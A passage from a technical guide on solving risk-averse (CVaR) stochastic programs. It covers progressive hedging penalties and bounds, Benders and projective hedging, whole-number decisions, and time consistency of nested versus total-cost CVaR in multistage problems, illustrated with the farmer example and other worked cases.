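These are the limits that the dual form places on the scenario weights. When the multipliers satisfy them, the best y equals f_s(x), and the scenario's problem becomes minimising (1 + u_s)f_s(x) + w_s·x. The lower bound is then an expected cost under adjusted probabilities.

The multipliers can go outside these limits during a run. In the worked run with costs of 1, 2 and 6, the first scenario's multiplier was outside them from round 3 to round 6, so those rounds have no finite lower bound. In the farmer's run with a penalty of 1, the multipliers settle at 6.67, −3.33 and −3.33 while the threshold rises slowly. The last two are below the permitted range of −2 to 8, so the lower bound stays infinite for thousands of rounds. mpi-sppy's developers warn that the solver then fails on these problems, so a missing lower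 bound is not necessarily a programming error.

One repair is to shrink all the multipliers towards zero by the same factor until they are within their limits. They still average to zero, so the lower bound is valid. After round 3 of the three-cost run, the multipliers −1.222, 0.444 and 0.778 shrink to −1, 0.364 and 0.636, which gives a lower bound of 4.18 against the true CVaR of 4.667. In the farmer's slow run, multiplying by 0.6 gives 4, −2 and −2, the correct final values. The run should continue with the original multipliers, because changing them would interfere with the algorithm.

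### Limits on the threshold

The more common fix is to set upper and lower limits on y. Guo (2018), in the dissertation *Solution methods and bounds*, takes these limits from the lowest and highest costs possible in any scenario and reports that they also speed up progressive hedging.

The highest possible cost may not exist, though. The farmer could buy unlimited wheat for no reason, so the cost has no maximum. mpi-sppy can instead use the worst scenario cost of the risk-neutral plan. This is a valid upper limit because of a chain of inequalities:

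VaR of the best plan ≤ CVaR of the best plan ≤ CVaR of the risk-neutral plan ≤ worst cost of the risk-neutral plan.

The middle step holds because the risk-neutral plan has the lower mean. If its CVaR were lower too, it would beat the best plan on the blended objective. For the farmer, the limits are −167,667, the lowest possible cost in a good year, and −48,820, the cost of the risk-neutral plan in a bad year.

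Finding the risk-neutral plan requires solving the extensive form, which the planner often hoped to avoid. For large models, the developers suggest working out a limit on y by hand. The farmer spends at most 130,000 on planting and needs to spend at most 98,000 on feed, so y cannot exceed 228,000.

A loose upper limit gives a finite lower bound, but the bound may be too low to be useful. With multipliers of −3.33 in the average and good years, each extra dollar in the upper limit lowers the bound by 89 cents. Raising the limit from −48,820 to 228,000 therefore lowers the bound by about 246,000, more than the size of the optimum. Better multipliers reduce this loss, and it disappears once they are within their permitted range.

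The limits must be the same in every scenario. If they allowed the good year's copy of y only the costs possible in a good year, they might exclude the correct threshold, and the run would then converge to a wrong answer or not at all.

### When to stop

The planner can stop when the bounds are close enough, even if the residuals are not yet small. Reducing the gap far below the sampling error has little practical value. In the earlier example with normally distributed costs, 1,000 scenarios at α = 0.95 gave a CVaR of about 141 with a standard error of 1.56, or 1.1%. Tightening the optimisation gap from 0.1% to 0.001% would not make that plan noticeably more reliable. The bounds apply only to the listed scenarios, so the final plan still needs the test on fresh ones.

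In problems with whole-number decisions, the two bounds may never meet, even with the best prices, because the lower bound lets each scenario choose a different plan. Eberhard, Linderoth and colleagues add an inner loop of linear approximations to progressive hedging and prove that their version converges to the best lower bound that prices can give. According to mpi-sppy's *Spokes*, this method takes longer to produce a bound than the standard calculation, but the bound is generally tighter.

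Solving scenarios in groups can also help. Guo tested this on a three-stage portfolio problem with CVaR at α = 0.8 and 100 scenarios, treating each group as a small extensive form:

| Scenarios per group | Rounds | Seconds per round | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4.5 | 909 |
| 10 | 36 | 11.8 | 425 |
| 20 | 25 | 16.9 | 423 |

Grouping scenarios in tens halved the total time, but larger groups saved almost no more time. In the same tests, large penalties made the lower bound oscillate, while small ones made it rise smoothly but slowly.

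### Changing the penalty during a run

Several methods adjust the penalty during the run, one of them by comparing the two residuals. JuMP's version multiplies r by 1.3 when the disagreement is more than 15 times the dual residual, and divides it by 1.3 in the reverse case. In the farmer's slow run, the copies agree while the threshold keeps moving, so this rule would reduce the penalty every round. Applied to y alone, it would bring the threshold from −115,406 to −56,800 in about 37 rounds instead of 44,000.

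The adaptive penalty helped less in JuMP's own test. It got through the early phase of steady increases in fewer than 20 rounds, compared with about 50 for the fixed penalty, but both runs needed slightly more than 210 rounds in total.

Naepels and Woodruff instead recompute the cost-based penalty as the algorithm runs, dividing by the current disagreement between the copies. The penalty therefore grows as the copies come together, which is meant to keep the price updates from becoming too small. They warn that the penalty can explode if the copies agree too early, so they update it only when progress slows. This risk seems serious under CVaR. In the slow farmer's run, the copies of y agree almost perfectly, so dividing by their disagreement would raise a penalty that is already far too large.

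The rules were tested on scheduling power stations, with five scenarios and 20 rounds. A gradient-based penalty, computed once, left a gap of 0.002% between the bounds, compared with 0.025% for the software's usual cost-proportional penalty. Updating the gradient-based penalty in every round took longer and left a gap of 0.004%. Updating it only when progress slowed gave a gap of 0.002%, no better than computing it once. The test used only one problem, with expected cost as its objective.

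The method in *A scenario-cluster-based and enhanced progressive hedging algorithm* (Dan Dije, Djeumou Fomeni and colleagues, 2026) changes the penalty when it detects stagnation or oscillation. Its average estimated gap on 800 test problems was 1.88%, compared with 35.86% for a commercial solver. The method also rounds solutions and groups scenarios, so these averages do not isolate the effect of the penalty rule. The test problems did not involve CVaR.

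The convergence theorem of Rockafellar and Wets assumes a fixed penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove convergence with changing penalties if the changes die out quickly enough. In their experiments, they allowed changes only after rounds 5, 10, 20 and 40, by at most a factor of two each time. A planner can likewise tune the penalty for a set number of rounds and then hold it fixed.

### Stopping the scenario solvers early

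Scenario solutions can be rough in the early rounds, when the prices are still poor. To decide how rough, Zhang and colleagues give each scenario an error budget before the round begins:

new budget = progress in the last round + a fixed share of the old budget.

The budget and the progress are both squared distances that cover the plan and the prices. The solver stops when its squared error is below a fixed fraction of the budget. Large steps therefore allow rough solutions, and the tolerance tightens as the run converges. Each new budget keeps a share of the old one, so that a round with no measured progress does not reduce the budget to zero and require the next solution to be exact.

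Because the tolerance is known in advance, each scenario can stop without waiting for the others. In their main test, each problem had four stages, 64 scenarios and 80 variables per scenario. The table shows averages over ten linear-type problems with weak coupling between variables:

| Method | Rounds | Scenario evaluations | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly exact solutions, fixed penalty | 610 | 8,464,744 | 165.0 |
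| Error budget, fixed penalty | 607 | 519,625 | 10.3 |
| Error budget, adaptive penalty for each stage | 129 | 102,906 | 2.1 |

The budget cut the work by 94% without adding any rounds. The adaptive penalties then cut the number of rounds by nearly four-fifths. This resembles the effect of a separate penalty for y, because the later stages of the test problems were up to 100 times more sensitive than the first. But the problems were synthetic, and none involved CVaR. They were also strongly monotone, a condition that makes convergence easier and that CVaR problems generally do not meet. The adaptive rule also keeps each penalty between a tenth and ten times its starting value, so it could not lower the farmer's penalty on y from 1 to 0.00006.

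If a solver stops early, the cost of its best solution may be above the true minimum, and averaging such costs can give a false lower bound. The program should average the solver's own lower bounds instead, even if this leaves a wider gap.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of y agree but rise or fall by a constant small amount | Penalty on y too large | Use about β divided by the spread of scenario costs |
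| Copies stay apart and the common plan barely moves | Penalty too small | Raise it for the variables concerned |
| Prices and the lower bound keep swinging widely | Penalties on the original decisions too large | Lower them, then keep them fixed |
| No finite lower bound | Multipliers u outside their permitted range | Shrink them for the bound, or put limits on y |
| Lower bound above the upper bound | Prices do not average to zero, or scenario solvers stopped early | Use equal penalties across scenarios and the solvers' own lower bounds |
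| Plan has settled but the upper bound is poor | The bound uses an old y | Recompute CVaR from the scenario costs |
| Gap stops shrinking in a whole-number problem | Prices alone cannot close it | Try larger scenario groups or an exact method |

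## When another solver fits better

If the model fits in memory, solving the extensive form with a standard solver should be the first attempt. If this works, the planner doesn't need penalties or stopping tests. The solver also reports how close its plan is to the best one, handles a limit on CVaR as easily as a CVaR objective, and allows whole-number decisions.

Bareilles and colleagues tested progressive hedging on a water and power problem with 20 dams, six stages and 32 scenarios. A commercial solver took about a second to solve the whole problem. A single scenario took about 0.02 seconds, so one round of progressive hedging would take about 0.64 seconds on one processor. Solving the whole problem directly therefore took less time than two rounds would.

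The size of the extensive form is easy to estimate in advance. In a two-stage problem with CVaR, the number of variables is

first-stage decisions + 1 + scenarios × (recourse decisions + 1).

The farmer's model has 3 + 1 + 3 × 7 = 25 variables, and with 1,000 scenarios it would have 7,004, which is still small. The extensive form becomes impractical with fewer scenarios when each scenario is large, as when the recourse is a year of hourly decisions.

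### Benders decomposition

Benders decomposition, which stochastic programmers also call the L-shaped method, keeps the first-stage plan in a small master problem and gradually improves the master's estimate of each scenario's cost. A round has three steps:

1. Solve the master problem to get a trial plan.
2. Fix that plan and find the cheapest recourse in each scenario. The solver also reports how the cost would change with the plan.
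3. Add this information to the master as a linear constraint, called a cut.

For example, take the farmer's best-mean plan (170/80/250), which costs −48,820 in a bad year. An extra acre of wheat yields 2 tons to sell for 340 and costs 150 to plant, so it lowers the cost by 190. An extra acre of corn lowers it by 274 and an extra acre of beets by 316. The cut is

bad-year cost ≥ −48,820 − 190(x₁ − 170) − 274(x₂ − 80) − 316(x₃ − 250).

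For the 100/100/300 plan, the right-hand side is −56,800, equal to the plan's cost. For 0/100/400 it is −69,400, but the true cost is higher, at −45,400, because the farmer would have to buy wheat and sell surplus beets cheaply. A cut never overestimates a convex cost, so the master's optimum is a lower bound. The CVaR of any trial plan is an upper bound.

With CVaR as the objective, the threshold y and the excess variables e_s all stay in the master:

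minimise y + Σ p_s e_s / (1 − α), with e_s ≥ θ_s − y and e_s ≥ 0.

θ_s is the master's estimate of the cost in scenario s and must satisfy every cut for that scenario. Until the first cuts are added, each θ_s needs a lower limit, such as the scenario's hindsight cost. The scenario problems contain neither y nor e_s, so they are the same as for expected cost. Because y has no copies, it needs no multipliers or penalty and can move any distance in one round, unlike in the farmer's slow run, where it rose by only 1.33 dollars a round.

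If a trial plan leaves some scenario with no possible recourse, the master problem gets a feasibility cut that rules the plan out. The farmer's problem never needs such a cut, because the farmer can always buy feed.

The master can also do without a separate excess variable for each scenario. Fábián, in *Computational aspects of risk-averse optimization in two-stage stochastic models*, describes a version with a single variable t for the average overrun. For any group of scenarios, t must be at least the sum of p_s × (cost − y) over that group. There are far too many groups to list, but the solver needs only the group that currently costs more than y. For the costs 1, 2 and 6 at α = 0.5, starting from y = 0, the run is:

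| Trial y | Costs above y | New cut | Lower bound on CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 6 | t ≥ 3 − y | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | t ≥ (6 − y)/3 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 2, 6 | t ≥ (8 − 2y)/3 | 4.667 |

The next trial value is y = 2, where the bound is exact. According to Fábián, every study that compared the two forms on single-stage problems, such as portfolios, found that the single-variable form was much faster on large instances.

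For two-stage problems, the choice between separate and combined cuts is less clear. Separate cuts for each scenario give the master problem more information but make it larger. They tend to work better unless scenarios greatly outnumber the first-stage constraints. Combined cuts scale better as scenarios are added, but it often takes a large number of scenarios before they work better than separate cuts. Fábián recommends a compromise that stores the information from each scenario and combines it into one cut. If the stored information shows that the master problem's estimate for a trial plan is too optimistic, the method adds a cut without solving new scenario problems.

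### A test on battery sizing

In *Online Learning-Based Adaptive Hybrid Benders Decomposition for Risk-Averse Optimal Sizing*, Ahmad, Ben Elghali and Ahmed (2026) sized batteries for four sites that share electricity, one of which has solar panels. The first-stage decisions are battery capacities and grid subscriptions. The recourse decisions are hourly energy flows over a year, which take roughly 385,000 variables per scenario as the model is written. With 500 scenarios, the extensive form would have about 193 million variables.

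They minimised the investment cost plus the CVaR of operating cost at α = 0.90, and compared plain Benders decomposition with a selective version. The selective version puts one stressful scenario into the master problem in full. In most rounds it solves only some of the others, and a small statistical model, trained during the run, predicts which ones matter for the tail. Every fifth round it solves all the scenarios, because the upper bound depends on all their costs.

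| | 100 scenarios, plain | 100 scenarios, selective | 500 scenarios, plain | 500 scenarios, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 75 | 25 | 69 | 35 |
| Scenario problems solved | 7,500 | 1,220 | 34,500 | 7,820 |
| Minutes of solving | 45 | 8 | 178 | 41 |
| Peak memory (GB) | 8.6 | 7.7 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| Objective (euros) | 77,535 | 77,534 | 78,836 | 78,837 |

Both versions reduced the gap between the bounds to below 0.003%, and the selective one was four to six times faster. The test doesn't separate the effect of choosing scenarios from the effect of having a scenario in the master problem. Memory use hardly changed between 100 and 500 scenarios, since only a few scenario problems are in memory at once. This is a strong reason to use Benders decomposition when the extensive form is too big.

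Changing the scenario list mattered much more than changing the solver. Moving from 100 to 500 scenarios raised the objective by 1.7% and cut the recommended battery size at the solar site from 66 to 57 kilowatt-hours. Ahmad and colleagues compared only versions of Benders decomposition, so their results don't show whether progressive hedging would have been faster.

### Solving only some scenarios in each round

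Progressive hedging can also skip scenarios, as the randomised version by Bareilles and colleagues does. On one processor, this version did about as well as the original on their dam problem, so choosing scenarios at random brought little benefit by itself.

The benefit came from using several processors without waiting for the slowest. In a test with seven processors and four artificially slowed scenarios, the version that waited for every processor solved about 1.5 times as many scenario problems as a single processor did in the same time, and the version that didn't wait solved four times as many. The step size that guarantees convergence without waiting was too small to be practical. A larger step worked on this problem, but with it the method failed to converge on others.

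Both versions need a fixed scenario list. *An Adaptive Sampling-based Progressive Hedging Algorithm for Stochastic Programming* (Zhang, Zhang and Sen, 2024) presents a method that lets the list grow during the run, which suits a planner who has a simulator. The method also searches for the size of each price update, so that the result depends less on the penalty. In preliminary tests on four standard linear problems, it tended to need fewer scenario problems than the original or randomised versions when the problem required a long list. The tests used expected cost. With CVaR, a short early list could be misleading because it leaves so few scenarios in the tail.

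Projective hedging, by Eckstein and colleagues, lets the planner choose which scenarios to solve in each round. It stores the latest answer from every scenario and the multiplier at which that answer would be optimal without a penalty. It uses these to compute a region that must contain every solution, then moves the common plan and the multipliers towards that region. Old answers can still be used to compute the region, so the method converges on convex problems as long as no scenario goes unsolved for more than a fixed number of rounds. The proof assumes that the set of permitted plans is bounded, so with CVaR it is safest to put limits on y.

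To decide which scenarios to solve next, they compute for each one

p × (common plan − stored answer) × (current price − stored price).

This score is never negative just after a scenario has been solved. It can become negative as the plan and prices change, and the scenarios with the most negative scores are solved again first. Suppose the town ordering road salt has a stored answer of 4 truckloads for a mild winter, with a stored price of −4. If the common order is now 7 and the price is −8, the score is 0.5 × 3 × (−4) = −6, so the stored answer is out of date.

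They tested the method on two problems, always in groups of 1,000 scenarios:

| Problem | Scenarios | Processor cores |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone network, two stages | 20,000 | 48 or 240 |
| Telephone network, two stages | 100,000 | 240 or 1,200 |
| Telephone network, two stages | 1,000,000 | 2,400 |
| Production planning, five stages | 1,000,000 | 600, 1,200 or 6,000 |

Projective hedging was only slightly faster than progressive hedging on the network problem when every group had its own set of cores. Its advantage grew when five groups shared a set, because progressive hedging took five times as long per round, while projective hedging solved only one group in five each round and its progress per round fell by less than a factor of five. On the production problem, projective hedging was clearly faster in every configuration, with the largest advantage when ten groups shared a set.

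These results are good evidence for using projective hedging when there are few processors relative to the number of scenarios. However, they all concern expected cost. Eckstein and colleagues also acknowledge that a specialised algorithm would beat both methods on the smaller network problems. mpi-sppy's *APH* documents a ready-made implementation.

### Separating the cost from the constraints

Bùi's block-activated method also lets the planner choose which scenarios to process, and it reduces the computation for each scenario by splitting the work into separate steps. One step considers only the cost, another finds the nearest point that satisfies the constraints (a projection), and an extra set of prices brings the two results together.

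For CVaR, the cost step again comes down to finding the scenario weight q, now without the constraints. Suppose the cost is linear, c·x, and the step starts from a plan x and threshold y that already include the price adjustments. With step size g, the plan moves to x − gqc and the threshold to y − g + gq. Setting the new cost equal to the new threshold gives

q = (c·x − y + g) / (g(1 + |c|²)),

or the nearest permitted value if this lies outside the range from 0 to 1/(1 − α). For example, if the cost is 3x, with x = 4, y = 10, g = 1 and α = 0.5, then q = 0.3. The plan moves to 3.1, and the cost and the threshold are both 9.3.

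The projection is trivial if the only constraints are upper and lower limits on each variable. With the farmer's land and feed constraints, it requires solving a small quadratic problem, so the saving would be smaller.

In Bùi's test against progressive hedging, each of the 2,000 scenarios had 300 variables, and a laptop processed them one at a time. The medians over the ten problems were:

| Method | Rounds | Total seconds | Seconds without the stopping test |
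|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive hedging | 306 | 423 | 411 |
| Bùi, all scenarios each round | 1,042 | 141 | 99 |
| Bùi, 60% each round | 1,561 | 161 | 99 |
| Bùi, 20% each round | 5,654 | 368 | 142 |

Skipping scenarios did not help here, partly because checking for convergence after every round took so long. The speed came from the simpler steps, which suited these problems because the only constraints were that no variable be negative, and the cost step could reuse a matrix factorisation from the start of the run. Progressive hedging had to run an iterative solver for every scenario. For CVaR, the method therefore looks most promising when the constraints are similarly simple.

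### Whole-number decisions

The convergence theorem does not cover whole-number decisions, so progressive hedging may cycle forever or settle on the wrong plan. Suppose a firm can buy 0, 1 or 2 machines, and two scenarios are equally likely:

| Machines | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in scenario A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Cost in scenario B | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Expected cost | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The best plan is to buy none. With r = 2 and a starting plan of 0.5, the average of the hindsight plans, scenario A's solution is 1 in every round, while scenario B's is 0, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 0. After six rounds, the common plan and the multipliers return to their starting values, so the run repeats forever.

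With r = 10 and the same start, both scenarios return 0 in the second round and stay there. But if the run starts from 2, both return 2 at once and stay there. Agreement between the scenarios therefore no longer proves that a plan is optimal. The lower bound from the multipliers remains valid, but in this example it cannot rise above 0.25, far below the optimal value of 2.

The gap is often much smaller in practice. Kothari, Luedtke and Marshall (2026), in *Aggregated Column Generation for Two-Stage Stochastic Mixed-Integer Programs*, cite evidence that the best bound from prices is often very close to the optimum. Progressive hedging can therefore still be useful as a heuristic that supplies good plans, with a bound on how far they are from the optimum. In 2026 tests by Dan Dije and colleagues, an enhanced version left far smaller gaps than a commercial solver, which supports this view.

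Benders decomposition can handle integer decisions in the first stage, since only the master problem has to become an integer program. Integer decisions in the recourse stage are harder because the recourse cost is then no longer convex in the first-stage plan. An ordinary cut might overestimate that cost and rule out the best plan.

Column generation is another way to compute the best bound from prices. Its master problem mixes candidate solutions for each scenario so that the first-stage plans agree on average, and the resulting prices guide the search for new candidates. The master problem needs one agreement constraint for every first-stage decision in every scenario, which means 50,000 constraints for 50 decisions and 1,000 scenarios. Kothari and colleagues start with a single combined constraint per decision and split it only where the scenarios disagree. On two kinds of test problem,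 their method reached the same bound with far fewer constraints and substantially improved column generation. Column generation computes only a bound, so a planner who needs a proven optimum must combine it with a branching search.

### Choosing a method

Before choosing, it helps to time a few scenario problems. A run of progressive hedging takes roughly

rounds × scenario problems per processor × seconds per problem.

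In the telephone network test, a group of 1,000 scenarios took 20 to 25 seconds on six cores. With five groups per set of cores, a round takes nearly two minutes. If the CVaR problem needed 250 rounds, as in Sun and colleagues' random problems, the run would take about eight hours.

| Situation | Method to try first |
|---|---|
| The extensive form fits in memory | Direct solution |
| Many scenarios, few first-stage decisions, continuous recourse | Benders decomposition |
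| Large scenario problems and about one processor per scenario or group | Progressive hedging |
| Several scenarios or groups per processor | Projective hedging |
| A simulator instead of a fixed list | Sampling-based progressive hedging, or a fixed sample with tests on new scenarios |
| Simple constraints and a cost step with an explicit formula | Bùi's method |
| Whole numbers in the first stage only, model too large to solve directly | Benders decomposition with a whole-number master |
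| Whole-number recourse, model too large to solve directly | Progressive hedging for plans, with a separate lower bound |

These are starting points, since few of the tests behind them used CVaR. A quick check is to cut the scenario list until the extensive form is solvable, then run the candidate methods on that short list and compare their answers and run times.

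## Decisions taken in several stages

In a two-stage problem, the natural choice is to apply CVaR to the total cost. With three or more stages, the planner decides again after part of the uncertainty has resolved, and could measure risk again at each stage. Homem-de-Mello and Pagnoncelli (2015), in *Risk aversion in multistage stochastic programming*, find no consensus on how to measure risk in these problems. The choice matters because a planner may prefer one option in advance and another when the decision is due, like the firm that planned to repair its machine and then wished it had paid the maintenance fee.

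### Three ways to apply CVaR

A node is a decision point together with everything that happened before it. Scenarios that pass through the same node share the decision taken there. If Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃ are the costs of three stages and Z₁ is already known, the main candidates are:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Total-cost CVaR | CVaR(Z₁ + Z₂ + Z₃) |
| Nested CVaR | Z₁ + CVaR(Z₂ + CVaR(Z₃ at the node)) |
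| Expected conditional CVaR | Z₁ + CVaR(Z₂) + E[CVaR(Z₃ at the node)] |

Rockafellar's algorithm and mpi-sppy minimise the first.

The third measure, expected conditional CVaR, does not let a gain in one stage offset a loss in another. Suppose the second stage costs 5 or −5 with equal probability and the third stage always reverses it. The total cost is always 0, and so are the first two measures. At α = 0.5, the third measure is 5, because it counts the possible loss in the second stage in full. The measure overstates the risk for a firm that can borrow between stages, but may suit one that has to pay each bill as it arrives.

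A simpler approach is to add up the CVaR of each stage's cost as seen from the start. Homem-de-Mello and Pagnoncelli illustrate the problem with this using a seller who makes units for 2 each and can sell them for 3 in the second stage or 10 in the third. Second-stage demand is 5 or 10. Third-stage demand is 3 or 7 if second-stage demand was 5, and 1 or 12 if it was 10. The two outcomes are equally likely in each case. With α close to 1, minimising the sum means preparing for a demand of 5 followed by 1, which cannot happen. The seller therefore makes six units and plans to sell five in the second stage and keep one for the third. If second-stage demand is 5, this plan brings in 25, whereas selling three and keeping three would bring in at least 39.

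Khojaste and colleagues use another version in their study of backup power, applying CVaR to the costs of single hours pooled over a repeating daily and yearly cycle. Ten hours of shortage in a row then count the same as ten scattered hours. They consider consecutive power cuts more harmful, so they also try models that discourage them.

### A plan that the planner later rejects

Suppose a project will reach node A or node B with equal probability. At B the cost is always 10. At A the planner can either pay a fixed cost of 5 or take a gamble that costs 0 or 8 with equal probability. The objective is expected cost plus CVaR at α = 0.5.

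| | Gamble at A | Fixed cost at A |
|---|---|---|
| From the start: expected cost + CVaR | 7 + 10 = 17 | 7.5 + 10 = 17.5 |
| Once at A: expected cost + CVaR | 4 + 8 = 12 | 5 + 5 = 10 |

The gamble is better when judged from the start, but the fixed cost is better when judged at A. The probabilities and costs at A are the same in both rows, but different outcomes make up the tail. From the start, the worst half of the probability is exactly node B. Even the gamble's bad outcome costs less than 10, so the choice at A cannot affect CVaR, and the planner chooses by expected cost alone. Once the project reaches A, node B is no longer possible, so the worst half must come from A's own outcomes, and it consists of the cost of 8.

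The scenario weights show the same change. At the start, CVaR gives B a weight of 2 and both of the gamble's outcomes a weight of 0, but at A it gives the cost of 8 a weight of 2. A planner who is risk-averse about the whole project therefore plans to act at A as if risk-neutral.

Pure CVaR has the same problem. In the seller's case at α = 0.3, the best plan for total cost is to make 12 units, sell five early and keep seven. If early demand turns out to be 10, the seller does better on CVaR by selling ten and keeping two. Compared with keeping two, keeping seven brings in 15 less if late demand is 1 and 35 more if it is 12. The difference comes from how much of each outcome falls in the worst 70%:

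- From the start, the low-demand outcome has probability 0.25, all of it in the tail, and the tail has room for 0.2 of the better outcomes. The loss counts as 0.25 × 15 = 3.75 and the gain as 0.2 × 35 = 7.
- At the node, the low-demand outcome has probability 0.5, and the tail still has room for only 0.2 of the better one. The loss now counts as 7.5 and the gain as 7.

Homem-de-Mello and Pagnoncelli call a risk measure consistent if, in every problem and at every node, some plan that was optimal at the start is still optimal when the planner re-solves the rest of the problem. Others call this property time consistency. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, point out that it depends on which objective the planner will use at the later nodes. If the planner applies the same measure again to the remaining outcomes, few measures are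 consistent. Among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of the total cost, only the expected cost and the worst case satisfy the recursion that guarantees consistency.

### The nested recursion

Nested CVaR is consistent because the planner builds it up backwards from the last stage. Each node has a value V:

V(node) = the minimum over decisions of [ cost at this stage + ρ(V at the next nodes) ],

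where ρ is CVaR or a blend of CVaR and the mean. This is dynamic programming, in which the planner solves one stage at a time and passes only the values back. A lower value at a node can never raise the value at an earlier one, so the best decision at the node is also best for the whole plan.

The weights in a nested blend must add up to 1. With weights of 1 and 1, a certain cost of 10 would count as 20 after one application of ρ and 40 after two. Halving both weights gives these results for the project:

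| Measure | Gamble at A | Fixed cost at A |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 8.5 | 8.75 |
| Nested | 9 | 8.75 |
| Expected conditional | 8 | 7.5 |

The nested and expected conditional measures both choose the fixed cost from the start, as the planner will at A.

Nested CVaR without the mean can still leave a tie between plans. In the project, the value at node A is 8 with the gamble and 5 with the fixed cost, but the value at B is 10 either way, so the nested CVaR is 10 for both options. A solver that handles the whole problem at once may therefore return the gamble, even though the fixed cost is better at A. Shapiro and Pichler show that working backwards always gives a consistent plan, and that any positive weight on the mean makes every optimal plan consistent.

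The main objection to nesting is that the objective is hard to interpret. A manager can understand "the average cost of the worst 5% of years", but not a CVaR of CVaRs. Guigues and Römisch (2012), in *Sampling-Based Decomposition Methods for Multistage Stochastic Programs Based on Extended Polyhedral Risk*, point out that it is generally hard to find a physically meaningful risk measure that leads to the nested equations. They start instead from a risk measure of accumulated costs that planners can interpret, chosen so that dynamic programming still works.

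Shapiro and Pichler interpret the nested value as the total price of insurance bought one stage at a time. Rudloff, Street and Valladão (2014), in *Time Consistency and Risk Averse Dynamic Decision Models*, show that it is a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the planner would accept in place of the uncertain outcome. Both interpretations are correct, but a manager cannot use either to judge how severe a bad year would be.

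Nested CVaR can also become more cautious with each application. One application can multiply a scenario's probability by up to 1/(1 − α), so n applications can multiply it by up to 1/(1 − α)ⁿ. At α = 0.95, this limit is 20 for one application, 400 for two and 8,000 for three. Nested CVaR can therefore be as cautious as a single CVaR at level 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ, which is 0.9975 for two applications at 0.95. To keep the overall limit at 20 over five applications, the planner would need a level of only about 0.45 in each.

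This is an upper limit, and nested CVaR can even be lower than total-cost CVaR. For four equally likely scenarios with costs of 12, 12, 0 and 0, and α = 0.5, the total-cost CVaR is 12. If the first scenario has a node to itself and the other three share one, the shared node's CVaR is 8, because its worst half contains all of the 12 and half of one 0. At the start, the worst half of the probability consists of the first node and a third of the shared one, so the nested value is (12 + 8)/2 = 10. The nested value also depends on when information arrives, and would be 12 if the planner instead learned at once whether the cost would be 12 or 0.

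### Solving each form

For total-cost CVaR, Rockafellar's algorithm needs only one threshold y, at the root of the tree, however many stages there are. The final multipliers can also indicate inconsistency. In the project they give weights of 2 at B and 0 at A, which shows that the tail at A has no effect on the plan.

Expected conditional CVaR needs one threshold at each node except those in the last stage. With three stages, a scenario contributes

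Z₁ + y₁ + max(0, Z₂ − y₁)/(1 − α) + y₂ + max(0, Z₃ − y₂)/(1 − α).

All scenarios share y₁, but only those that pass through the same second-stage node share y₂. A tree with ten branches at every node and 100 scenarios therefore has 11 thresholds, one y₁ and ten y₂. The objective is again an expected value with extra variables, so Homem-de-Mello and Pagnoncelli could solve a pension fund problem with standard risk-neutral software. Guo wrote the model scenario by scenario for progressive hedging and found tight lower bounds for portfolio, production and power-plant investment problems. The earlier advice on penalties and limits for y applies to every threshold.

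The extensive form of a nested CVaR problem is still linear if the stage costs are, with a value and a threshold at each node and an excess variable for each branch. But a node's value depends on all the scenarios that pass through it, so the objective is not a sum over scenarios and progressive hedging doesn't apply directly. Planners can instead use stochastic dual dynamic programming, a multistage method related to Benders decomposition that samples scenarios going forward and adds cuts going backward. Guigues and Römisch adapt it to their own risk measures. Planners can sometimes avoid a special algorithm by making bad scenarios more frequent and then minimising expected cost, as Liu and Shapiro (2019) do for Brazil's power system in *Risk Neutral Reformulation Approach to Risk Averse Stochastic Programming*.

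Collado and colleagues split a nested problem by scenario using its dual form. They show that a nested measure is the highest expected total cost over a set of scenario probabilities, which come from multiplying the permitted reweightings along each path through the tree. For fixed weights δ and prices λ on disagreement, each scenario can be solved alone:

minimise δ_s × cost in scenario s + λ_s·x.

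Solving a master problem with these answers then gives new weights and prices that raise the lower bound. The master problem grows with the number of scenarios because it optimises over all the weights and prices together, whereas progressive hedging updates its prices by a simple rule.

They tested the method on a manufacturer that buys ten kinds of parts, learns the demand for five products, decides how many of each to assemble, and finally learns the storage costs. The risk measure was the mean plus a multiple of the average amount by which the cost exceeds the mean, not CVaR. The table gives running times, presumably in seconds:

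| Demand scenarios × storage-cost scenarios | Direct solution | Decomposition, full tree | Decomposition, shortened tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0 | 309 | 287 |
| 100 × 100 | 98 | 28,316 | 1,547 |
| 200 × 200 | 5,767 | 54,336 | 4,722 |
| 300 × 300 | Out of memory | – | 20,622 |

Because no decisions remain in the last stage, the shortened version can move the risk of storage costs into the scenario problems, which keeps the master problem small. Collado and colleagues write that both versions beat the direct solution at 200 × 200, but their table shows that the full-tree version took more than nine times as long as the direct solution. This fits the earlier advice to try a direct solution first if the model fits in memory.

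### What a planner who re-solves carries out

Many planners carry out only the first decision, wait for new information and then solve the problem again. The decisions they take are therefore the first steps of a series of different plans. If the risk measure is time-inconsistent, the combined result of these decisions can be worse than the result expected from any of the plans.

Rudloff and colleagues give the example of an investor who starts with 1 unit of wealth and invests over two periods. A safe asset keeps its value, and a risky one doubles or halves in each period with equal probability. The investor maximises half the mean of final wealth plus half its average over the worst 5% of outcomes. Here, that average is the final wealth in the worst outcome.

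Under the best plan, the investor puts half the money in the risky asset. After a fall, wealth is 0.75 and the investor moves everything to the safe asset. After a rise, wealth is 1.5 and the investor puts it all in the risky asset, since a fall would then leave 0.75, no worse than the outcome after a first fall. But an investor who solves the problem again after a rise sees 0.75 as a new worst case and moves everything to the safe asset instead.

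| Policy | Mean final wealth | Worst final wealth | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the original plan | 1.3125 | 0.75 | 1.031 |
| Solve again after the first period | 1.125 | 0.75 | 0.938 |
| Nested objective (always safe) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Re-solving lowers the objective by 9.1%. It also leaves the investor worse off, by the original objective, than taking no risk, because the first investment was worthwhile only if followed by a second one that the investor was never going to make.

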